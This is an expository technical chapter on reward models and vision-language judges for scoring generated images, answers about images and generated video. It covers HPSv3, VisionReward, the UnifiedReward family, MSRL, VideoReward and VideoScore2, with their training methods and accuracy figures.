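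Instead of a single score, HPSv3 predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each image. It treats the score as a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. To get the probability that A wins, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all possible pairs of scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\,\mathcal N(r_A \mid \mu_A, s_A^2)\,\mathcal N(r_B \mid \mu_B, s_B^2)\,dr_A\,dr_B$$

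Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed this method for language models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They simplify the integral by noting that the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $s_A^2+s_B^2$. The remaining integral has no simple formula, so they draw random differences from this distribution and average the resulting probabilities. Each draw is the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal sample, so the gradient can reach both outputs.

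Suppose image A's mean score is 3 points above image B's. With no spread in the scores, the predicted chance that the annotator chooses A is 95 percent. If each image's score has a spread of 2, that chance falls to 82 percent. The spread raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.20 when the annotator chooses A, but lowers it from 3.05 to 1.69 when the annotator chooses B. Training therefore reduces the spread on comparisons that the scorer predicts correctly and increases it on those it gets wrong.

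The spread also limits the damage from wrong labels. If the annotator clicked B by mistake, the correction to the gap between the means has a strength of 0.95 without the spread and 0.43 with it. Some bad clicks can therefore widen the spread instead of erasing a real difference in quality. For ranking, the spread matters only during training, because the image with the higher mean always has more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

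Sun and colleagues tested the method on text by reversing a growing share of the training labels. They measured the model's uncertainty by how much the score distributions of different outputs overlap, rather than by their spread alone, because a large spread matters little if the means are even further apart. The uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell again, as it should, because labels that are almost all reversed are consistent with one another.

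The spread of an individual image is harder to interpret. An ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer can also express an 82 percent chance, by giving the images a gap of 1.5 and no spread. One comparison can't distinguish a large gap with a lot of uncertainty from a smaller gap with none. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for a model that uses the normal distribution's cumulative curve in place of the logistic function. Multiplying every mean and every spread in that model by the same number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are. The proof doesn't apply exactly to HPSv3, because the logistic function has a fixed width, but that width matters less as the spreads get larger.

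Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding coarse ratings of single outputs, such as bad, normal and good. If the thresholds between these ratings are 0 and 2, an output with an 84 percent chance of exceeding the lower threshold and a 16 percent chance of exceeding the upper one must have a mean score of 1 and a spread of 1. HPSv3 has no such ratings, so a large spread is not a reliable sign that people would disagree about an image.

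In Ma and colleagues' own test, the spread improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points on three test sets and by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic. A larger gain on Pick-a-Pic would make sense because its labels are single clicks by untrained users, but its test set has only 500 examples, so 2.2 points is about eleven examples.

The evidence for the larger backbone is mixed. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-H under the same conditions as Qwen2-VL with the ordinary loss. CLIP-H got 63.5 percent on the HPD v3 test set, against 76.3 for Qwen2-VL, and 63.9 on Pick-a-Pic, against 70.6. But PickScore, which also starts from CLIP-H, reaches 70.5 on Pick-a-Pic, so the shared training conditions probably didn't suit CLIP. Joint processing doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either, since the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL beat CLIP on HPD v3 but was less accurate on the other three test sets, even with the spread.

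### The Arena scorer

Ban and colleagues' scorer, trained on Arena votes, uses a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, but a simpler output. Its input is a fixed instruction, the prompt, the image and a special end marker. In this type of model, the vector at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the vector at the end marker can combine information from the whole prompt and image. A single linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of this vector's entries, using learned weights. The loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with no spread.

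Ban and colleagues slightly alter every training image at random to make the scorer less sensitive to small technical differences. They change brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5 percent each, shift the hue a little, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a popular generator's images are all slightly more saturated than its rivals', a scorer could learn to reward saturation instead of the qualities that made people vote for the images. The random changes make such small differences a less reliable clue, but they are too small to hide a strong preference for vivid color.

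The network trains on each vote only once, so it can't lower its training loss by memorizing individual votes. Memorization was the main danger with ImageReward's much smaller dataset.

| Scorer | Starting network | How prompt and image combine | Output | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | Cross-attention between words and patches | One score | About 130,000 |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | Product of two vectors | One score | 583,747 |
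| HPS v2 | CLIP-H | Product of two vectors | One score | 645,090 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Joint processing in a language model | Mean and spread | About 1.5 million |
| Arena scorer | Qwen3.6-27B | Joint processing in a language model | One score | About 5.6 million |

### How much data a scorer needs

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on sets of different sizes and measured its preference accuracy on the same 466 test prompts.

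| Training prompts | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | 63.18% |
| 4,000 | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 65.14% |

BLIP's similarity score, without any preference training, gets 57.76 percent. The first 1,000 prompts therefore add 5.3 points and the next 7,000 add only 2.1. The test set has 6,399 comparisons, which gives each figure a sampling error of at least 0.6 points, so the gains from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts and from 4,000 to 8,000 could be due to chance, though the overall rise is more convincing than any single gain.

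Data from other sources can also help. HPSv3's accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test was 2.2 points higher after training on the full mixture than after training on Pick-a-Pic alone, even though the mixture contains only part of Pick-a-Pic. On ImageReward's test, the gain over training on ImageReward's data alone was 1.3 points.

Ban and colleagues measured the value of training data by how much the resulting scorer improved a generator. They fine-tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev separately with versions of the Arena scorer trained on different numbers of votes, keeping the other rewards the same. Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the resulting images with those of the original generator. A win rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement.

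| Votes used to train the scorer | Win rate of the fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

The generator improved with more votes, but unevenly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 7 points, the next fivefold increase added almost nothing, and the last elevenfold increase added 3. The 95 percent interval for the final figure is 0.617 to 0.666, which accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Each result comes from one training run, so repeating the training could change this pattern.

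The smaller versions are also copies that Ban and colleagues saved during the single pass through the full set, not scorers trained separately on fewer votes. Each update used about 1,000 votes, so the 10,000-vote version had received only about ten updates. Its weak result may be due as much to too little training as to too little data. Someone with only 10,000 votes might get a better scorer by going through them several times, perhaps with some layers frozen.

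The choice of judge also matters. Ban and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with PickScore in place of the Arena scorer. Although the Arena scorer had learned from nearly ten times as many comparisons, with images from much newer generators, the two judges disagreed about which scorer was better to train on. Gemini gave the PickScore version a win rate of 0.581, compared with 0.642 for the full Arena version. GPT-5.4 reversed the order, with 0.611 for PickScore and 0.561 for Arena.

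## Vision-language models as judges of images and of answers about images

HPSv3 and the Arena scorer use vision-language models to produce a number. A vision-language model can also give its verdict in words, and researchers then usually call it a judge. To get a verdict from a judge, developers read the probability it gives to the word "yes", add up its answers to a fixed list of questions, or let it write a comparison that ends in a choice.

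### The probability of "yes"

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer can therefore ask "Is image 2 better than image 1?" and use the probability of "yes" as a score, without generating any text.

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained judges of this kind at ByteDance, starting from vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The input is a prompt, two images and an instruction that lists criteria, such as whether the objects, the style and any lettering match the prompt. Each training answer contains a "yes" or "no" and a reason written by a stronger model, SEED-VL 1.5. In one example, the answer is "yes" because the prompt asks for a dog with white ears and the dog in image 1 has black ears. Wu and colleagues do not give the number of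 training comparisons.

Write $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the raw outputs that the model turns into probabilities. If nearly all the probability goes to these two tokens, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid A, B, x) \approx \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, but its input is no longer a difference between two separate scores. The network computes the input from both images together, so it can compare the dogs' ears directly. But the verdicts aren't guaranteed to be consistent. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its verdict when the images swap places.

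Training a generator requires a score for each new image, so a judge that compares pairs of images needs a second image to compare it with. Wu and colleagues used the original generator to make several images per prompt, ranked them with the judge, and kept the best as references. A new image's score is the probability that it beats the reference. Using the best two of 16 images as references gave a final result of 83.6 on the measure described below, while using the worst two gave 80.6, probably because almost any new image beats a poor reference, so the scores differ little.

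The main test fine-tuned ByteDance's image generator Seedream 3.0 on the judge's score. People then checked whether its images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The result rose from 74.1 out of 100 without a judge to 74.9 with the smallest judge and 84.8 with the largest. This measures only how well the images matched the prompts, not whether people liked them more.

The "yes" token accounts for little of the improvement in Wu and colleagues' own comparison, although they argue that it suits a language model better than an added scoring layer. With 8 billion parameters, an ordinary scorer that outputs a number brought Seedream to 80.7. Switching to the probability of "yes" for single images gave 81.0, and adding a reference image gave 81.6. Training on written reasons added another 2 points. The judge gives its verdict before any reason when it scores images, so the reasons must have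 helped by changing the weights during training.

### A fixed checklist

The probability of "yes" doesn't show why one image scored higher than another. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the group that made ImageReward, splits the judgment into 61 yes-or-no questions about an image and 64 about a video. Such a list of questions is called a rubric.

The questions come from graded scales. To rate an image's clarity, annotators chose from very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. That choice answers four questions: whether the image is very clear, whether it is at least clear, whether it is not blurry, and whether it is not completely blurry. An image rated "clear" gets no, yes, yes, yes. Annotators rated 48,000 images on 18 scales and 33,000 videos on 20, which comes to about 1.5 million choices. Xu and colleagues count 5 million annotations because each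 choice answers several questions.

They fine-tuned the vision-language model CogVLM2 to answer the questions, using about as many "yes" as "no" examples for each question so that it couldn't do well by always giving the more common answer. On a separate test, it answered 79 to 84 percent of questions about images correctly, depending on the topic, compared with 62 to 73 percent for GPT-4o.

To combine the answers, let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The score is a weighted sum:

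$$R = \sum_{i} w_i a_i$$

Logistic regression on human comparisons finds the weights $w_i$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with only 61 adjustable numbers in the score, so fitting it takes far fewer comparisons than training a neural network. Xu and colleagues used 44,000 image pairs, but 200 pairs gave 77.6 percent accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, and accuracy stopped rising at 81.3 percent with 4,000 pairs.

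A "yes" is always meant to be the better answer, but some weights came out negative because the questions overlap. For example, any image that is very clear is also clear, so regression can give one of those two questions too much weight and offset it with a negative weight on the other. Xu and colleagues set negative weights to zero and repeated the regression until the weights stopped changing. A generator trained on the score therefore can't raise it by turning a good answer into a bad one.

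VisionReward's final accuracy on HPD v2 was 81.7 percent. HPS v2 reached 83.3 percent, but it had been tuned on that test set. On 500 new image pairs, VisionReward scored 59.5 percent and PickScore 57.6 percent, a difference smaller than the sampling error. For images, VisionReward's checklist is therefore about as accurate as an ordinary scorer, and its weights show how much a badly drawn hand matters compared with dull colors.

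The weights are the same for every prompt, though, and a difference that no question covers doesn't affect the score. A fixed list of questions is especially poorly suited to judging prompt fidelity because each prompt describes something different. The image checklist has only one question about prompt fidelity, and VisionReward uses a separate model, VQAScore, to answer it.

### A written comparison

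Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a judge called UnifiedReward to compare generated images, generated videos, answers about images and answers about videos. Because it writes its verdict, it can adapt to the prompt, either stating a preference such as "image 1 is better than image 2" or rating a single output when asked.

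The training set combines about 236,000 examples from existing collections. These include 36,000 comparisons of generated images, mostly from HPD, and 32,700 ratings of such images. Training used the standard language-model loss, which raises the probability of each token in the correct answer. Where a collection included explanations, the judge learned to write those too.

Training on all four tasks helped with each of them. On GenAI-Bench, a set of comparisons between generated images, the judge reached 70.9 percent, while one trained only on generated images reached 64.0. With as many training updates as the joint judge, the single-task judge reached 65.0. The extra updates only repeated the same examples, so the experiment rules out longer training as the explanation but not more varied data, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage isn't merely due to more data.

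The starting model mattered about as much. UnifiedReward was built on LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters. The same training applied to Qwen2.5-VL, also with 7 billion parameters, gave 76.0 percent.

### Learning to write reasons

Few preference datasets include detailed reasons for people's choices, so developers usually take examples of reasoning from a stronger model and then train the judge on the choices themselves. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned UnifiedReward into a judge called UnifiedReward-Think in three steps.

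GPT-4o first compared pairs of generated images, rating each image on several qualities and adding up the ratings. UnifiedReward was then trained to imitate about 5,000 examples of this reasoning, all of which led to the recorded choice. Next, UnifiedReward wrote its own reasoning for the rest of the data, which covered all four tasks, and was trained on the reasoning that reached the recorded choice.

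The judge was trained on the comparisons it got wrong, using a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each comparison, the judge writes eight evaluations. An evaluation earns one point for following the required format and one for choosing the recorded winner. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight evaluations have the right format but only two pick the winner. Those two earn 2 points each and the other six earn 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two correct evaluations get +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58, so training makes the text of the correct evaluations more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every value is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. A KL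 penalty keeps the judge's outputs close to those of the model before this training.

The table gives the accuracy after each step on GenAI-Bench's image pairs and on VL-RewardBench, which tests judges of answers about images.

| Training | Generated images | Answers about images |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 67.5% |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 68.6% | 66.9% |
| After training on its own correct reasoning | 72.0% | 72.1% |
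| After reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| UnifiedReward with reinforcement learning but no written reasons | 71.3% | 69.0% |

Imitation alone taught the judge the form of an evaluation but made its choices slightly worse. The full training improved its judgments of answers by 6.3 points and its judgments of images by 1.6, plausibly because a judge can check an answer's claims one at a time, while a preference between two pictures is harder to break into steps.

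The trained judge keeps most of the gain when it gives its verdict without written reasons, scoring 71.9 percent on images and 73.1 percent on answers about images. As in RewardDance, the written reasons seem to help mainly during training.

A judge can make the correct choice for unsound reasons. If it guesses, it is right half the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever it wrote. Wang and colleagues argue that adding up ratings ties the verdict to the reasoning, but the reward depends only on the format and the final choice, so false ratings that add up to the right winner receive the full reward.

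#### UnifiedReward-Flex

Like VisionReward, UnifiedReward-Think applies much the same criteria to every prompt. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, UnifiedReward-Flex, to choose criteria that suit the prompt. For images, it always assesses the match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics, but it varies the specific points under each of these headings and can add further headings. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction" and checked whether the picture showed an act of healing. It picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner.

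The judge first learned to imitate 90,000 evaluations by GPT-5.2, half of images and half of videos. The next stage used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. The judge wrote two evaluations of each remaining pair. If only one chose the winner that people had chosen, it became the preferred text. If both did, GPT-5.2 picked the better-reasoned one and people checked its decision. If neither did, the pair was of no use. DPO then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the two texts, with the score of a text $y$ defined as

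$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the text under the judge in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

On GenAI-Bench's image pairs, the judge's accuracy was 71.5 percent after imitation and 73.4 percent after DPO, compared with 72.3 percent for UnifiedReward-Think. When DPO training left out the pairs in which both evaluations were correct, accuracy was 72.0 percent, so most of the gain from DPO came from training on GPT-5.2's judgments of the reasoning. The gap between the two judges was wider on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a harder test, where this judge scored 69.2 percent and UnifiedReward-Think scored 66.0 percent.

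#### MSRL

Comparisons of images are expensive to collect, while comparisons of text are plentiful. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a judge to reason using mostly text. They started with the vision-language model InternVL3.5 and trained it on 40,000 text comparisons with reasons from HelpSteer3. They then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 more text comparisons, with rewards like those of UnifiedReward-Think. They kept the part of the network that processes images frozen.

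To move from text to images, Wang and colleagues replaced each image or video in 20,000 comparisons with a caption by GPT-5, so that the judge could train on visual tasks while still reading only text. The judge also got a small reward for naming the task correctly, because choosing between two pictures differs from choosing between two answers. Next, it wrote several evaluations of each example using the caption. The researchers kept those that agreed with the majority, selected the one with the highest confidence, and trained the judge to produce both the caption and that evaluation from the picture. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with the actual images and videos.

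The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6 percent for a judge trained only on the same visual comparisons. On GenAI-Bench's image pairs, the scores were 75.7 and 70.2 percent. Leaving out the text stage lowered the VL-RewardBench score to 68.8 percent, and leaving out the final stage with real images lowered it to 72.6 percent. The 72.6 percent result doesn't show that the judge can do without visual comparisons, because the captioned examples come from the same sources and have the same kind of labels.

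The experiment also included an ordinary scorer that outputs a number and was trained on the same visual comparisons. On generated images, it beat the simple written judge by 72.3 percent to 70.2 percent with 8 billion parameters and by 69.0 percent to 62.3 percent with 4 billion, so giving verdicts in words is not an advantage in itself. The written judge overtook the scorer only after the extra training on text.

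### How much of the supervision is human

| Judge | Reasons it learned to imitate | Verdicts it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | About 5,000 by GPT-4o, then its own | Labels in existing collections, some of them from models |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 90,000 by GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's at first, then human choices on about 10,000 pairs |
| MSRL | 40,000 from HelpSteer3, then its own | 400,000 labeled text comparisons and 40,000 visual ones, half with captions by GPT-5 |

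UnifiedReward-Flex depends most on another model, GPT-5.2. Its data included 100,000 pairs labeled by people, but 90,000 of them went into the imitation stage, which trained it to copy GPT-5.2's whole evaluation, including the choice of winner. The loss in that stage didn't include the human choice. Human choices were used only in the DPO stage, where GPT-5.2 still chose between two correct evaluations, subject to a human check.

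The amounts of information differ even more. A human choice between two images provides a single bit, while an evaluation contains hundreds of words about which qualities matter and how each image rates on them. Human choices can correct a judge that picks the wrong winner, but the judge learns what to look for from the model it imitates. If GPT-5.2 overlooks a flaw that bothers people, the judge can learn about it only from pairs in which that flaw decided the human choice.

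Datasets described as human preference data may include labels produced by a model. Wang and colleagues call UnifiedReward's training set a human preference dataset, but 51,000 of its 236,000 examples come from ShareGPTVideo, which a language model labeled.

### Answers about images

A judge of written answers instead compares two texts about the same image or video, and the main fault to catch is a hallucination, a claim that the image or video doesn't support. Asked what a kayaker is wearing, one model may answer "yellow" and another "a yellow jacket and a red helmet". The second answer is more helpful if the kayaker is wearing a red helmet and worse if not, so the judge has to check the picture.

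Early scorers were poor at checking answers against images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a scorer for their model LLaVA-RLHF on 10,000 human comparisons of answers about images. They asked annotators to pay particular attention to hallucinations. The scorer was a vision-language model of that time, so it tended to miss the same things as the model it scored. If both wrongly detected a helmet, mentioning the helmet could raise the score, and further training would make the error more common. They therefore gave the scorer human-written captions and, for multiple-choice questions, the correct option, none of which the answering model received.

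The scorer could now check a claim against a reliable description, not just its own reading of the image. But this works only for images that someone has already described, and a short caption may omit a true detail that a good answer mentions. MSRL's judge writes its own caption before it reasons, so it needs no human description, but if it misreads the image, the mistake can carry over from the caption into the verdict.

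Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected 120,000 human-annotated comparisons and trained a reward model that writes a critique, then gives a score based on it. The model learned to write critiques from annotators' notes that GPT-4o had expanded. Training LLaVA-OneVision on the comparisons improved its conversational ability by 19.5 percent and its safety by 60 percent on the team's tests.

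The scorer itself does less well on other tests. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is right on 50.5 percent of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, which is no better than chance. UnifiedReward-Think gets 72.5 percent right. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters gets only 21.8 percent right, so it usually prefers the false answer. The benchmark's pairs were chosen because small models get them wrong, which exaggerates the effect, but the result shows that an off-the-shelf model can do worse than chance at judging hallucinations.

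Chen and colleagues' own scorer, VL-MDR, outputs scores without writing any text. It uses the question and image to select three of 21 dimensions, such as object location or counting, then scores the answer on each and combines the scores with weights that depend on the question. It gets 73.1 percent on VL-RewardBench overall, compared with 71.5 for UnifiedReward-Think in the same table, so a scorer can adapt its criteria and catch hallucinations without writing reasons.

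Its training data began as 414,200 comparisons, some labeled by people and some by AI. Chen and colleagues kept the 77.6 percent on which three large vision-language models all agreed with the original label. This filter discards every comparison in which a person noticed a false claim that one of the models missed, although those examples could teach a scorer to catch such errors.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared several designs and also settled on a plain numerical score, which a two-layer network computes from the output of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the model on a mixture of visual and text-only comparisons and found that the text-only data helped with judgments about images, particularly on safety and mathematics. This agrees with MSRL's result, although BaseReward doesn't write out reasoning. A model can therefore learn part of judging an answer without pictures,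 such as how to follow an argument or recognize a harmful reply.

### Speed, order and ties

UnifiedReward takes about one second to give a direct answer and three seconds to give one with a brief reason. A set of 100 images forms 4,950 pairs, so comparing every pair one after another at three seconds each would take about four hours, while rating each image once at one second would take less than two minutes. A knockout tournament needs only 99 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best image.

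A judge's running time matters less in fine-tuning, where generating the images takes most of the time. Wang and colleagues measured 102 seconds per training step for the generator FLUX.1-dev with PickScore, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 143 with UnifiedReward-Flex.

Judges that write out their verdicts are also prone to position bias, as Chen and colleagues note: the verdict can depend on which candidate comes first. The tests of UnifiedReward-Flex put the two candidates in random order, so a judge can't score well just because the better image is usually in the same place. Each verdict still depends on the order it happened to get, however. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes this dependence, but takes twice as much computation. For example, if a judge gives B a 70 percent chance of being better when B comes second and 55 percent when it comes first,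 the average is 62.5 percent.

Verdicts in words are coarser than numbers. Two images with the same answers to all of VisionReward's questions get the same score, however different they look. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini rated so many pairs as ties that the researchers left those ties out when they calculated accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. UnifiedReward-Think, by contrast, picks a winner even when people see no difference, because its training data contained no ties.

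A bare choice also doesn't show how close the decision was. The judge can evaluate the same pair many times, and the votes can be counted. With 16 votes, MSRL's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 75.9 to 77.5 percent, but this took 16 times as much computation. The probability of "yes" gives a finely graded score in a single pass.

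## Scoring generated video

A generated video can have faults that don't show in any single frame. A ball may hang in the air, a walker's scarf may change color halfway across the street, or the runners in a race may hardly move. A video scorer therefore has to judge motion, consistency over time and physical plausibility, as well as the appearance and prompt fidelity that image scorers judge.

Annotators also need time to watch the clips. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected 182,000 comparisons of clips that mostly last about five seconds. Playing every pair once takes roughly 500 hours, and three annotators judged each pair. Scorers save computation by skipping frames. Liu and colleagues' scorer uses two frames per second, or about ten images from a five-second clip, so it can miss a hand that passes through a cup for a fifth of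 a second.

### Scoring a clip frame by frame

The simplest way to score a video is to run an image scorer on each frame $f_t$ and average the results:

$$R(x, f_1, \dots, f_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, f_t)$$

The average of per-frame scores doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of a waterfall scores the same when it is played in reverse, with the water flowing upward. The average also favors still clips. It can't be higher than the best frame's score, so a clip that only repeats that frame scores at least as high as the original. Movement can also lower the average by blurring some frames or leaving people in awkward poses.

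Adding a separate measure of consistency can further favor clips with little movement, because common measures give higher scores when neighboring frames look alike. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang et al., 2024) compared several such measures with human ratings. Frame similarity, measured with the image network DINO, had a correlation of 0.30 with people's ratings of consistency but −0.38 with their ratings of how much the clip moved.

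People's other ratings also favor clips with little motion. A simpler similarity measure correlated at 0.33 with their ratings of visual quality, probably because the generators of the time made more visible errors when things moved. A scorer trained on such ratings could learn to favor near-still clips even if every rater had judged carefully.

Developers still use image scores for video, but they use them alongside other scores. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) describes four scores. Two rate the aesthetics and prompt fidelity of whole videos, and two rate the same qualities in single images.

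### VideoScore

He et al. trained VideoScore on VideoFeedback, a dataset of 33,600 clips from 11 generators, rated by 20 people, and 4,000 real clips that automatically received top marks. The raters gave each generated clip 1 to 3 points for visual quality, consistency over time, amount of movement, prompt fidelity and agreement with common sense. Reviewers later raised some of the best ratings to 4.

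Raters agreed most often on movement, giving matching scores 91 percent of the time in a trial with 100 clips. They matched 79 percent of the time on visual quality, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.09. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when most clips get the same rating, because raters can then agree often without distinguishing good clips from bad ones.

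On held-out clips, VideoScore's ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o. But the test clips came from the same sources as the training clips, and 80 of the 760 were real videos that automatically received top marks. VideoScore's training did not prepare it well for newer generators. When Liu and colleagues tested it on pairs of clips with a clear winner, it chose correctly 71.7 percent of the time when the clips came mostly from older generators, but only 50.2 percent of the time when they came from modern ones, about the same as guessing. Most clips in VideoFeedback, its training set, last two or three seconds and have low resolution.

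### VideoReward

To keep up with newer generators, Liu and colleagues used 12 of them to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. For each pair of videos, annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on visual quality, motion quality and prompt fidelity separately. VideoReward, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on these judgments, scores each criterion separately.

Ties matter more for video because many pairs look equally good in some respect. On motion quality, annotators called about 59 percent of the test pairs ties. VideoReward therefore uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model with three outcomes. If $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, then

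$$P(A) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

where $\theta > 1$ controls how common ties are. Liu and colleagues set it to 5. Two clips with equal scores then have a 67 percent chance of a tie and a 17 percent chance each of winning. With a gap of 3, A wins 80 percent of the time and ties 19 percent.

The table shows accuracy with the ordinary model, which discards ties, and with the extended model. When ties count, each scorer is tested at the tie threshold that gives it the highest accuracy, so even random scores get 59.1 percent on motion.

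| Aspect and test pairs | Ordinary model | Model with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, all pairs | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Visual quality, clear winners only | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality, all pairs | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Motion quality, clear winners only | 73.5% | 72.4% |

The extension thus helps the scorer recognize when two clips are equally good, at a small cost in picking winners.

VideoReward also has to keep its scores for visual quality, motion quality and prompt fidelity separate. In an ordinary vision-language scorer, changing the prompt can change the visual quality score of the same clip. Liu and colleagues prevent this by placing the markers for visual and motion quality between the video and the prompt, so those two scores can't depend on the prompt. The marker for prompt fidelity comes after the prompt. With this change, accuracy on motion rose from 72.4 to 74.7 percent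 for pairs with a clear winner, and accuracy on visual quality fell by 0.7 points. Across all three aspects, the final scorer picked the overall winner 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for VisionReward, whose checklist also covers video.

Under the guidelines, annotators judging motion quality should look for clear movement and avoid still scenes, and the scorer is instructed to give largely static clips a low motion score. But the motion score can't depend on the prompt, so a faithful clip of a sleeping cat loses points for motion, and only the prompt fidelity score can reflect that the cat was supposed to lie still.

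### VideoScore2

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the rating for amount of movement, because movement depends mostly on the prompt. Its new dataset, VideoFeedback2, has 27,168 clips from more than 20 generators. Fifteen annotators rated visual quality, prompt fidelity and physical plausibility from 1 to 5 and added short comments. Movement was the aspect on which the researchers' earlier raters had agreed most. Without it, a clip that barely moves can lose points only if the prompt asks for motion or the stillness looks unnatural.

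Some of the human scores include a model's ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the annotators' comments into full explanations and rated the clips without seeing the human scores. When its rating differed from the annotator's by two points, the dataset records the average, as it does for 14 percent of a sample of 14,853 scores. When the gap was three points or more, Claude repeated its evaluation, and the researchers discarded clips whose ratings still didn't match.

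VideoScore2 is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL that writes an explanation before giving its three ratings. It was trained first to imitate the expanded explanations, then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for UnifiedReward-Think. An evaluation earned 1 point if all three ratings matched the recorded ones, less if some were off by one, and nothing if any was off by two or more.

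The researchers compared several scorers on 500 held-out clips, running ImageReward on individual frames. The table gives each scorer's correlation with the recorded ratings.

| Scorer | Visual quality | Prompt fidelity | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, on frames | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| VideoScore, updated version | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
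| VideoScore2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

ImageReward scores prompt fidelity better than the first VideoScore, since single frames often show whether the right objects are present, but it scores physical plausibility much worse. VideoScore2's clearest advantage is in scoring prompt fidelity. On physical plausibility, its score exactly matched the recorded rating 39.1 percent of the time, almost the same as the first VideoScore's 38.9 percent.

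VideoScore2 also benefits here from training on ratings of the same kind. On Liu and colleagues' comparisons of modern clips, with ties included, it scored 51.5 percent, against 59.7 for VideoReward and 54.1 for Q-Insight, an image scorer run on frames. An image scorer can therefore do well when two clips differ mostly in how they look. Training on written explanations may have hurt VideoScore2 on this test. After the imitation stage alone, a version trained without them scored 54.7 percent, compared with 50.8 for one trained with them. On VideoScore2's own test, however, the explanations raised accuracy from 32.2 to 39.8 percent.

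### When raters disagree

Averaging ratings hides disagreement. Suppose four people rate two clips from 1 to 5. All four give clip A a 3. Two give clip B a 1 and two give it a 5, perhaps because only half noticed a hand passing through a cup. Both clips average 3, so a scorer trained on averages learns to give them the same score.

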